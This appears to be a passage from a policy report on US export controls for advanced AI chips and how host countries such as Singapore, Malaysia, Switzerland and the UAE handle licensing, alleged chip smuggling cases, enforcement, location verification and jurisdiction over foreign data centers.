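Every host described so far, including Switzerland with its Alps supercomputer, runs its best AI systems on chips that stay under American export law after they arrive. The law binds the companies that make, sell, own and operate the chips, but not the host government, which can set its own rules for its data centers. But the host can't protect a local operator from losing its next shipment, and that threat gives American rules most of their force abroad.

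### Which chips the law covers

The Commerce Department sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. The strictest controls start at 4,800. They also cover chips above 1,600 that have high performance for their area, to stop companies from getting around the limit by selling several small chips in place of a big one.

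Many of these chips are made in Taiwan and never enter the United States, but they fall under American law because of the foreign direct product rule. The United States claims authority under this rule over a foreign-made chip if it was made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was built with American technology. Every leading chip factory depends on American machines and design software, so in practice the rule covers all AI chips from Nvidia and its main competitors.

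A chip can be subject to American law without needing a license. The November 2026 rule dropped a worldwide license requirement but, as Morrison Foerster points out, kept the global reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. An Nvidia server can therefore generally ship to a Swiss university without a license, but American law still applies if the university later sells it to a company in Singapore.

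### One shipment to Singapore

Suppose that a Singaporean cloud company with no foreign parent orders 2,000 Nvidia chips.

A host country cannot easily avoid the export rules by designing its own chips, because the checks begin at the factory. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip unless they can show otherwise. Nvidia's AI chips clearly are, so the presumption matters more to a Singaporean startup that designs its own chips and wants TSMC to make them. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips, as Singapore now does.

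A manufacturer then builds the chips into servers, often in yet another country. Export law usually exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster explains that sellers can't use this exemption if they know the servers will go to a data center that supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

Before shipping servers to Singapore, an exporter has to check the destination, the buyer and the use. Singapore as the destination is now enough to require a license. If the buyer's ultimate parent is American, the exporter can ship without a license and file monthly reports, the first due on December 1, 2026. If the ultimate parent is Chinese, the exporter needs a license to ship anywhere, even to Switzerland. The Commerce Department confirmed this on May 31, 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

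The chips' use matters if the exporter knows that the data center will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, which is about 760 H100s or roughly 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, so not asking does not protect an exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centers to look for indirect Chinese ownership of their customers.

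The buyer's duties continue after delivery. American export law treats a change of use or user within one country as a new transfer. If the Singaporean company first serves local banks and a year later rents 1,000 of its chips to an AI lab in Beijing, it needs a license, even though no chip has moved. It would need one even if it had bought the chips secondhand. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions."

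This is a big change from the department's earlier advice to companies. The law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that officials concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. The new rule controls what owners may do with the chips but does not regulate the rental itself, so it doesn't quite reverse that position. Morrison Foerster finds some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". A data center that relied on the old advice would have a decent argument, but it would have to make it while waiting for the department to approve its next order.

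A host can still do some business with Chinese customers. A data center can rent them a few hundred advanced chips without a license, but it can't multiply that allowance by spreading the chips across linked sites. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for shoppers and social media users. Officials will consider larger requests case by case. They haven't had time to build a record of decisions, so nobody can yet tell whether a license to serve Chinese AI labs will be difficult or practically impossible to get.

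### From a China rule to a world rule, and back

The Commerce Department introduced the modern controls on October 7, 2022. They required licenses to send the best AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. One of the limits was on the speed of connections between chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, for the Chinese market.

On October 17, 2023, the department dropped the speed limit, which brought the modified chips under the controls. It also extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries, using three existing lists that covered national security concerns, missile technology concerns and arms embargoes. The UAE was on the missile list and Kazakhstan on the national security list. Singapore, India and Switzerland were on none of them. For the first time, many governments outside the rivalry needed American permission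 for their own data centers. Companies with a Chinese parent also needed licenses wherever they were.

The tier rule of January 15, 2025, issued in the Biden administration's last week, went much further and divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy AI chips nearly freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. More than 120 other countries, including Switzerland, Singapore, India and the UAE, faced a limit on how many they could import in total.

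The standard cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed an agreement with the United States could double its cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer didn't count toward the cap, and approved companies could bring in more under separate limits. An approved American cloud company, for example, could place up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one of these countries. The cap would therefore have restricted local companies most.

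The cap was small by current standards. G42's 35,000 newer chips would have used up the UAE's allowance, though Switzerland's Alps has only about a fifth as many chips as the cap allowed. Neutrality didn't decide a country's tier. Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance, was among the 18 close partners, while neutral Austria was in the middle group with Switzerland.

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which chip companies and foreign governments had protested. But the text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, and lawyers could not be sure which older requirements still applied. Tech Times reports that this may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses for as long as 18 months, though Trump administration officials dispute whether there was a gap.

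The table shows what an ordinary local company in each country needed to buy AI chips under the successive rules.

| | October 2023 | January 2025 (never enforced) | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | No license | License, under a national cap | No license |
| India | No license | License, under a national cap | No license |
| Singapore | No license | License, under a national cap | License |
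| UAE | License | License, under a national cap | License, except for a few approved buyers |

Switzerland and India are back in their original positions. Singapore is worse off than it was under Biden's 2023 rule, and the UAE is somewhat better off because of its July 2026 deal. The current system has no national caps, so a country's total depends on individual decisions. This helps a host with good relations in Washington but is harder for one that wants to know in advance how many chips it can have.

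### Sales to China, and Congress

Hosts also have to watch which chips the United States lets companies sell directly to China. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a better version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026, a Commerce Department rule replaced the presumption of refusal for chips of about that level with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, a seller could ship at most half as many of these chips to China as it had sold in the United States.

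Direct sales of American chips to China reduce what a host can offer. A Chinese company that can buy H200s at home has less reason to rent chips in Malaysia, unless it wants newer models. When the United States tightens direct sales, Chinese companies will pay more for access abroad, and American officials will have more reason to suspect the countries that provide it. A host's business with China thus depends on American policy on both direct sales and access abroad, and the host has little influence over either.

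Congress could turn some of this into statute. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly put access over a network under the export control law. That would give the November rule a firmer legal basis and make it harder for a later administration to return to the old advice. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exporters to equip chips with a way to check their location, so it would affect every host that imports them.

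Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them or attach their contents to the annual defense bill. Nearly all the proposals would tighten the rules, so a host planning a ten-year data center should probably assume stricter controls than today's.

### What China can do in return

China has few advanced chips to withhold, but it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses to export seven of them. On October 9 it announced a much broader rule modeled on the American method. A foreign company would have needed Chinese permission to ship certain products from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. China also planned to review case by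 case exports for advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses.

Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and China suspended the October rule for a year. The threat had quickly won a concession, as the United States in turn suspended a rule that extended its blacklist to companies' subsidiaries. The episode showed that a small host can run short of Chinese materials as well as American chips. But actually cutting off rare earths would disrupt factories that Chinese companies also rely on and give competitors a reason to build refineries elsewhere, so China gains more from the threat than it would from a cutoff.

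China can also use its rules on investment and technology exports against companies that have already left the country, as it did with Manus. It has also objected to other governments' deals with the United States. In November 2025 its commerce ministry told Malaysia it had serious concerns about the trade agreement Malaysia had just signed.

China has directed most of its pressure over the chips themselves at domestic buyers. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the United States had just allowed back into the Chinese market, and questioned Nvidia about possible back doors. The Financial Times reported in September that China's internet regulator had told big technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia model. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centers had to use Chinese chips. When the United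 States agreed to allow sales of the H200, Chinese customs officers at first held the chips back. China has made no comparable public demand of foreign countries, and it would have little to offer them in place of Nvidia's chips.

A company in a host country can nevertheless get caught between the two legal systems. On May 13, 2025, the same day it dropped the tier rule, the US Commerce Department warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission. China's commerce ministry answered eight days later that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A data center operator in Kuala Lumpur could therefore, in theory, face punishment from Washington for installing Ascend chips and from Beijing for publicly refusing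 them on American orders. The operator's safest course is to buy other chips and give price or software as the reason.

### Whether Huawei is a real second supplier

A host with a good second supplier could ignore many of the US export rules. Huawei is the obvious candidate. Its Ascend 910C chip is usable, with around four-fifths of the H100's computing power, and Huawei makes up for the difference by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of the 910Cs and outperforms one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks on some measures, but it uses nearly four times as much electricity. The extra power use is a serious drawback in Singapore, though tolerable in a country where electricity is cheap.

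Supply is the bigger obstacle. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. Kessler had an interest in a low number, since it made the controls look effective. But Bloomberg reported that September that Huawei itself planned to make only about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Even if Huawei made that many and sold them all to the UAE, they would provide less computing power than the Nvidia chips in the UAE's preliminary agreement with the United States.

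American controls are one reason for the shortage. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes restrictions added in December 2024 on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor. Huawei needs both to make more chips. China is working on its own versions, and each improvement would make Huawei more attractive to foreign buyers. Chinese customers will probably take most of the extra chips first, though.

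The most telling evidence is that Chinese companies have accepted considerable trouble and legal risk to rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, even though their government wants them to buy Huawei's at home. If the domestic chips were good and plentiful enough, the November rule would have little to stop.

Older data center records show how small China's presence was before the latest boom. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States up to the third quarter of 2024. Chinese companies operated 6 percent of the projects with reported AI uses but accounted for almost none of the investment in them. Public data on Chinese projects are poor, so the true share is probably higher.

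Malaysia has come closest to openly adopting Chinese chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026 as part of a national AI system. The minister withdrew the remarks within a day, and the trade ministry said the project was private. The chips would not have changed Malaysia's dependence on Nvidia, but the announcement still drew comment from the White House.

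Huawei is a reasonable choice for a modest government cloud that runs free Chinese models for local users, and such a cloud would keep some services going if American supplies stopped. But Huawei can't supply a campus like Abu Dhabi's, and a host that buys from it may lose part of its American supply. For now, buying from Huawei is therefore more useful as insurance against a complete American cutoff than as leverage.

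### Whether changing the rules weakens American leverage

The United States changed the basic rules for chip exports in 2022, 2023, twice in 2025 and again in 2026, not counting individual deals. Critics think this erodes its influence. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, argues that the 2025 caps drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. Few of those negotiations have produced results, as Malaysia's experience suggests. A stronger version of the argument is that the changes themselves do the damage. A government that doesn't expect an American promise to last will offer less in return for it. The next country that Washington asks to join Pax Silica will notice that Singapore was added to the license list 11 months after signing.

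Uncertainty also makes it harder to finance a data center. The day after the November announcement, Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American data center company Digital Realty, reminded an audience in Singapore that "It's still an interim rule" (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). The public can comment until mid-January, and the Commerce Department may then revise the rule. It is also unclear which officials a host should talk to, because the department's own announcement (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

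Reactions to the November rule support the opposite view, that unpredictability makes hosts try harder. Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centers, saying the country didn't want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China. Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses and talked about the broader relationship with the United States, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. None of the three threatened to buy Chinese chips instead. G42 had likewise offered more safeguards each time its chips were delayed.

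For the moment, the second view fits the evidence better, mainly because Huawei can't supply enough chips. The hosts gave way because they had no other adequate source, and they would probably have done so under a strict rule that never changed. The leverage comes from strict rules and the lack of alternatives, while changing the rules often mostly does harm. That harm is small while Nvidia is years ahead. It would grow quickly if China began to export good AI chips in large numbers, because the governments that had been through the most reversals would have the strongest reason to switch.

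## Whether a host can stop chips from reaching the other side

A host that wants to keep getting American chips has to show that they stay where their buyers said they would. This is hard for a trading hub, because the company that pays for a server, the port it passes through and the data center that runs it can be in three countries. Each government sees only part of the deal, mostly through forms that the companies fill in themselves.

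Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 attributed about 18 percent of its revenue to customers with billing addresses in Singapore. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that a minister told Singapore's parliament in February 2025 that products delivered to the country made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Multinational companies often pay through a regional office and have the hardware sent straight to a data center elsewhere, so the gap isn't evidence of smuggling. But it means Singapore's customs officers never see most of the hardware that companies there pay for.

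### The Singapore server cases

In early 2025 an anonymous tip alerted Singapore's authorities to servers that might contain Nvidia chips. The servers were leaving for Malaysia, and possibly going on to an unknown destination. Prosecutors charged three men that February. By mid-November 2026 they had charged five people and six companies.

Most of the charges concern the Aperia Group, which consists of Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II). The prosecutors' main allegation, as reported in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips case* (2026), is that three Aperia executives conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The three, Alan Wei Zhaolun (chief executive), Jenny Lim (chief financial officer) and Aaron Woon Guo Jie (head of sales), also face money laundering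 charges. Li Ming, who controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life, is charged with fraudulent trading and making false statements to Super Micro.

The police seized about 1 million Singapore dollars from bank accounts. They also obtained an order barring the sale of a bungalow worth about 55 million Singapore dollars (US$43 million). They have not seized the bungalow, although AsiaOne's headline counts it as a seized asset.

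The fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges on November 13, 2026. Shi held senior posts at Superphi and NJ Global Financial, which allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. The police say Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that Shi is charged with consenting to money laundering by the two companies. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* calls the servers "smuggled" in its headline, which goes further than the charges.

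All of this is still alleged. *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) reports that Wei pleaded not guilty in July.

The prosecutors charged fraud because breaking American export law isn't a crime in Singapore. Lying to a supplier to obtain goods is a crime there, whatever the goods are, and carries up to 20 years in prison. The prosecutors therefore have to prove that the accused made false statements, but not that any chips reached China. A company that told its supplier the truth would not commit this kind of fraud, but American law narrows that gap by giving suppliers a strong reason to ask who the end user is. Singapore is therefore enforcing its own criminal law, but the false statements it prosecutes are answers to a question that suppliers ask largely because of American law.

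### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, involves far more money but has so far established less. The US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). In May 2025 the investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

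*Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) reports that the country's police and customs had been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025 over possible false declarations. Investigators wanted to know whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone to another country. The servers never entered the Singaporean market, so most of the evidence was in other countries' records.

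On June 24, 2025, American officials carried out a voluntary check at Megaspeed. The ministry says Singapore first learned of the American interest in the company through this check, so the two governments had been investigating it separately for months. The same day, Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive at the time, and took her passport. The police later asked the American authorities several times to help them get information from Supermicro, which was also the server supplier in the Aperia case, and say they received little.

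In February 2026 the police concluded that they didn't have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. They issued her a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Megaspeed and six other people are still under investigation, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

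The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when it emerged that Alice Huang had had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Some American officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang says he never gave her confidential information, and Singapore didn't investigate her for espionage. On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, which will probably cut them off from American goods. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) says the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any had occurred. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), and it has announced an audit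 to account for all its restricted chips.

On December 3, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that people smuggle Nvidia's advanced chips to China. His admission is strong evidence that smuggling happens because he had strong commercial reasons not to make it, though it isn't a court's finding.

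His testimony is much weaker evidence about Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof against Megaspeed but is still investigating. Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after getting the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes." The Commerce Department's request for records a month earlier may also have contributed to that decision.

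### Malaysia's permits and checks

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), but they need no permit to import the chips. Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, rented space in local data centers and brought its own servers. The trade ministry is now working with customs to find out whether any of those chips have left the country, and if so, whether legally. An import permit would have given officials a record of the chips to check against.

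The ministry changed its position within three days. On November 10 the trade minister said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because Malaysia had no credible evidence and no formal request from abroad. On November 13 the ministry announced its checks and denied that it had ever cleared the company. The prime minister said the same day that there had still been no formal request (Teoh (2026), *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The next week a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain (2026), *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

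Malaysia has a lot to lose if the United States decides that Malaysia can't control its exports. Data centers made up 43.9 percent of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned data centers had stalled, and one said that no lender will finance a company once the United States starts investigating it. The risk of losing loans may deter a company that needs them to build more than Malaysian customs does.

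### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates start from known cases and try to allow for the rest. The CNAS working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) used public evidence and a probabilistic model to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities on offer implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

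The research institute Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, so a newer chip can count as more than one. Indictments and investigative reporting gave evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI was 90 percent confident that the true total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would come from smuggled chips.

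The bottom of this range is slightly below the total from indictments and reporting, so the estimate relies heavily on those cases being real, and many are unproven. If a few of the largest are wrong, the true figure could fall below the range, although the estimate is more likely to be too low because some smuggling goes undetected.

Trade statistics provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page summarizes a September 2026 analysis of server trade in 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An exporter breaking the rules has a reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs, but American controls don't bind Chinese customs officers, so the shipment may still appear in China's import records. The two countries' figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as when only one counts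 goods in transit. At a rough price of $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, the gap would amount to about 85,000 chips, or an eighth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

The 917 servers in the Singapore prosecutions would account for only about 1 percent of the median estimate if each held eight H100s and all ended up in China, neither of which is established. Long prison sentences may deter others, but a few prosecutions don't show that a host has stopped diversion.

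| Estimate | Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 | Public evidence and a probabilistic model |
| Epoch AI, known cases | To the end of 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | Indictments and investigative reporting |
| Epoch AI, full estimate | To the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 | Known cases plus an allowance for undetected smuggling |
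| Epoch AI, Malaysian trade | 2024–2025 | More than $3 billion | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records |

### Registries, spot checks and chips that report their location

A registry would record each advanced chip, its owner and its location, much like the shared platform that the UAE proposed to Pax Silica. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme or something similar to enforce its existing controls and learn how people get around them. Malaysia could start by registering imports.

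But a registry is only as accurate as the declarations in it, and the Singapore cases are about false declarations. A national registry would also miss chips that local companies buy and install abroad. Governments would have to compare records, and Singapore's experience with its requests about Supermicro suggests that even friendly governments do this slowly.

An inspector can use spot checks to catch false declarations without examining every server. Suppose a company declares 1,000 servers at a site, but 50 of them are gone. If the inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those servers, the chance that at least one is missing is better than 95 percent.

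Inspections work only if the inspector chooses what to check, and Jensen Huang's account suggests that Nvidia's staff couldn't choose freely at Megaspeed. He also said that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before installation, so a stack of unopened boxes isn't suspicious in itself. A host could require companies to accept unrestricted checks as a condition of importing advanced chips. Officials would still have to repeat the checks, because each one shows only where the chips were that day.

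Chips could report their location between visits. Nvidia has developed a technology called Fleet Intelligence for this, and Jensen Huang told the senators that the company has deployed it. One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A computer in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. A slow connection can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer.

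A location check could show that a chip is somewhere near Singapore and not in Shanghai. It couldn't show whether the chip had crossed the strait to Malaysia, which matters for a host's own records, though little for a rule about China. A chip that is switched off or in a box can't respond, so a missing response is only a reason to send an inspector. Nvidia introduced location software in December 2025, but installing it was optional, and smugglers presumably wouldn't do so. Even if the Chip Security Act made such checks compulsory, it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already be in China.

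None of these methods shows who is using a chip over a network. The chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia may be where their owners declared them to be.

### Do these hosts enforce the rules, or react to pressure?

Singapore can fairly claim to enforce its laws on its own initiative. It opened its investigation after an anonymous tip and says no foreign government asked it to. It has charged senior executives with crimes that carry long sentences. In the Megaspeed case, its police repeatedly asked the American authorities for evidence, which suggests the government was not trying to avoid the matter.

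The timing suggests that Singapore may have been responding to visible American pressure, even without a formal request. The alleged lies to suppliers began in November 2023, but the investigation began only in February 2025. The month before, the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken American markets with a cheap and capable AI model, and American lawmakers had singled out Singapore in a letter calling for strict licensing for countries that wouldn't crack down on shipments to China. Shi was charged one day after Jensen Huang resigned over the Megaspeed scandal (Huang has since got his job back). Still, police work takes time, and the dates may be a coincidence.

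Malaysia fits that second reading better. Its permit rule followed public allegations of smuggling, and its trade ministry announced checks on Speedmatrix three days after the minister had seen no reason to investigate. No new evidence about Speedmatrix became public in those three days, but Jensen Huang resigned and the industry braced for new American controls.

If a government that reacts to publicity can't be a serious enforcer, then the United States isn't one either. It began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and visited the company in June 2025, but put it on the Entity List 17 months later, during the scandal. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before that.

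Singapore has shown it can investigate without being told to, but both it and Malaysia move faster when American officials are watching. The United States has also given them little reason to act early. Singapore had been prosecuting people for 21 months when the United States added it to the license list, and analysts expect the Megaspeed affair to put it under more pressure, according to CNA's *Nvidia-Megaspeed saga could squeeze Singapore's room in chips space* (2026). A host that sees this may conclude that it should do the minimum until a scandal breaks. American officials could encourage earlier action by publishing what a country has to do to get off the list.

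### What enforcement does to neutrality

Malaysia and Singapore both say they don't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore's fraud cases are consistent with this, because the law applies equally to lying to an American server company or a Chinese supplier of rare earths. In practice, the law still helps enforce American controls more than Chinese ones, because American suppliers sell the chips that people want to divert to China.

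Malaysia's permit rule is harder to reconcile with neutrality because it applies only to high-performance American chips. Malaysia issues the permits under its own law, but it wrote the rule to protect American export controls. It could require permits for all advanced chips, including Huawei's. This would add little burden, since there are few Huawei chips in the country, and the rule would formally treat both suppliers alike.

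Location checks would make a host less neutral. If every Nvidia chip in a country reports its position to an American company, that company can track the growth of the country's data centers, including those that serve the government. Chinese regulators, who have already asked Nvidia about back doors, would have reason to worry about Chinese customers' work there. If the United States accepted the results, a host could reduce the problem by having its own regulator run the checks and report only missing chips.

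Even so, a host that lets anyone ship chips on to China would soon have none to offer either side, so staying open to both requires some enforcement. How neutral that enforcement is depends on whether the host would do the same for China. If Beijing asked Singapore to investigate whether a company there had lied about the final user of Chinese rare earths, the fraud law would allow it. Singapore could then claim to be even-handed only if its police pursued that case as hard as they have pursued the one over the servers.

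## Who controls a data center on foreign soil

Singapore and Malaysia can check whether a declared chip is still in its rack, but finding out what the chip is computing and for whom is much harder. The people who know may be in other countries. One company often owns the building, another runs the computers and a third rents them, and each may answer to a different government.

| Layer | Who can inspect it | Who can seize it | Who can switch it off |
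|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Host government, utility | Host government | Host government, utility |
| Building | Landlord, host's police and safety inspectors | Host's courts | Landlord, host government |
| Operator (the company that runs the computers) | Its managers, its home government, the host for local staff and records | Host can take over the local branch, home government the parent company | Its managers, on their own decision or a government's order |
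| Chips | Owner, and American officials if the owner and host let them in | Host government, or lenders if the owner defaults | Operator |
| Software | Supplier, and the operator in part | Host can take copies, often without the passwords | Supplier, by closing accounts or withholding updates |
| Customers and data | Customer, and the operator if the data isn't encrypted | Courts with power over the operator or the customer | Customer, operator |

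The host state's powers are strong but crude. It can cut the electricity, but backup generators will usually run for a day or more, and once they stop, so does the work of every customer in the building. If it seizes the servers, it may not get the passwords and encryption keys. It could wipe the machines and start again, but it would need skilled engineers, and the suppliers would not make repairs.

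An operator can close a single customer's account within minutes from another continent. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. India had imposed no such sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A host country's courts can evidently help a customer fight a cutoff, at least in a country as important to Microsoft as India.

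Lenders now have a say too. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that they increasingly want proof of an American export license before they release money for chips, which affects part of a $48 billion lending boom in Southeast Asia. A bank in Kuala Lumpur or London can therefore stop a project over American rules before any American official has looked at it.

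### One building, three governments

Suppose an American cloud company rents a building in Singapore and installs 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A Chinese AI company rents 2,000 of them. Because the cloud company is American, it could have imported the chips for other customers without a license. But 2,000 H100s is more than twice the limit for Chinese customers, so the cloud company has obtained a license for this contract.

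If American officials suspect that the customer is training a model for the Chinese military, they can demand the operator's contracts, payment records and logs of which chips were busy and when. They may be able to tell from the logs that there was a large training run, but not what the model is for. If the customer encrypts its files well, the operator may not be able to read them either. The officials can't search the building without Singapore's consent, but they can revoke the license, and the operator would have to cut off the customer.

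If Singapore's police suspect a crime under Singaporean law, they can enter a data center with a warrant, question the staff and take servers. The government can't do much for a Chinese customer that has lost its service. It could order the operator to restore the service, but the operator would then have to break either Singaporean or American law. The operator would probably obey Washington and leave Singapore, because the United States controls its headquarters and future chip supply.

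Chinese officials have no power over a data center in Singapore, but they can question a customer's executives in Beijing and demand a copy of its model. The customer can send the model over the network without anyone in Singapore noticing.

Singapore can therefore stop all the work in the building, but it can't guarantee that any particular customer will keep its service. A host that wants to serve both rivals would find that guarantee more useful than the power to stop work. Hiring a Singaporean operator would help a little, because American officials would have less direct power over the staff and records. But a Singaporean company needs a license just to import the chips, so American rules make it easiest to use the operators over which the US government has the most control.

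### How much American companies operate

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how common foreign operators are. In mid-2024 they searched for data center projects in 193 countries, mostly with the AI search tool Perplexity, and reviewed the results by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

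| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, outside China | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Local company, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but these include many of the most expensive. Richardson and colleagues say that sites run by foreign companies account for about 53 percent of the investment, but this includes Chinese companies' sites inside China. Without those, the figure is 49 percent, nearly all of it American. Reliance on American operators is a problem for governments that build data centers at home to gain "digital sovereignty", meaning control over their own computing and data. They may pay for a site under their own law, but its operator must also obey American law.

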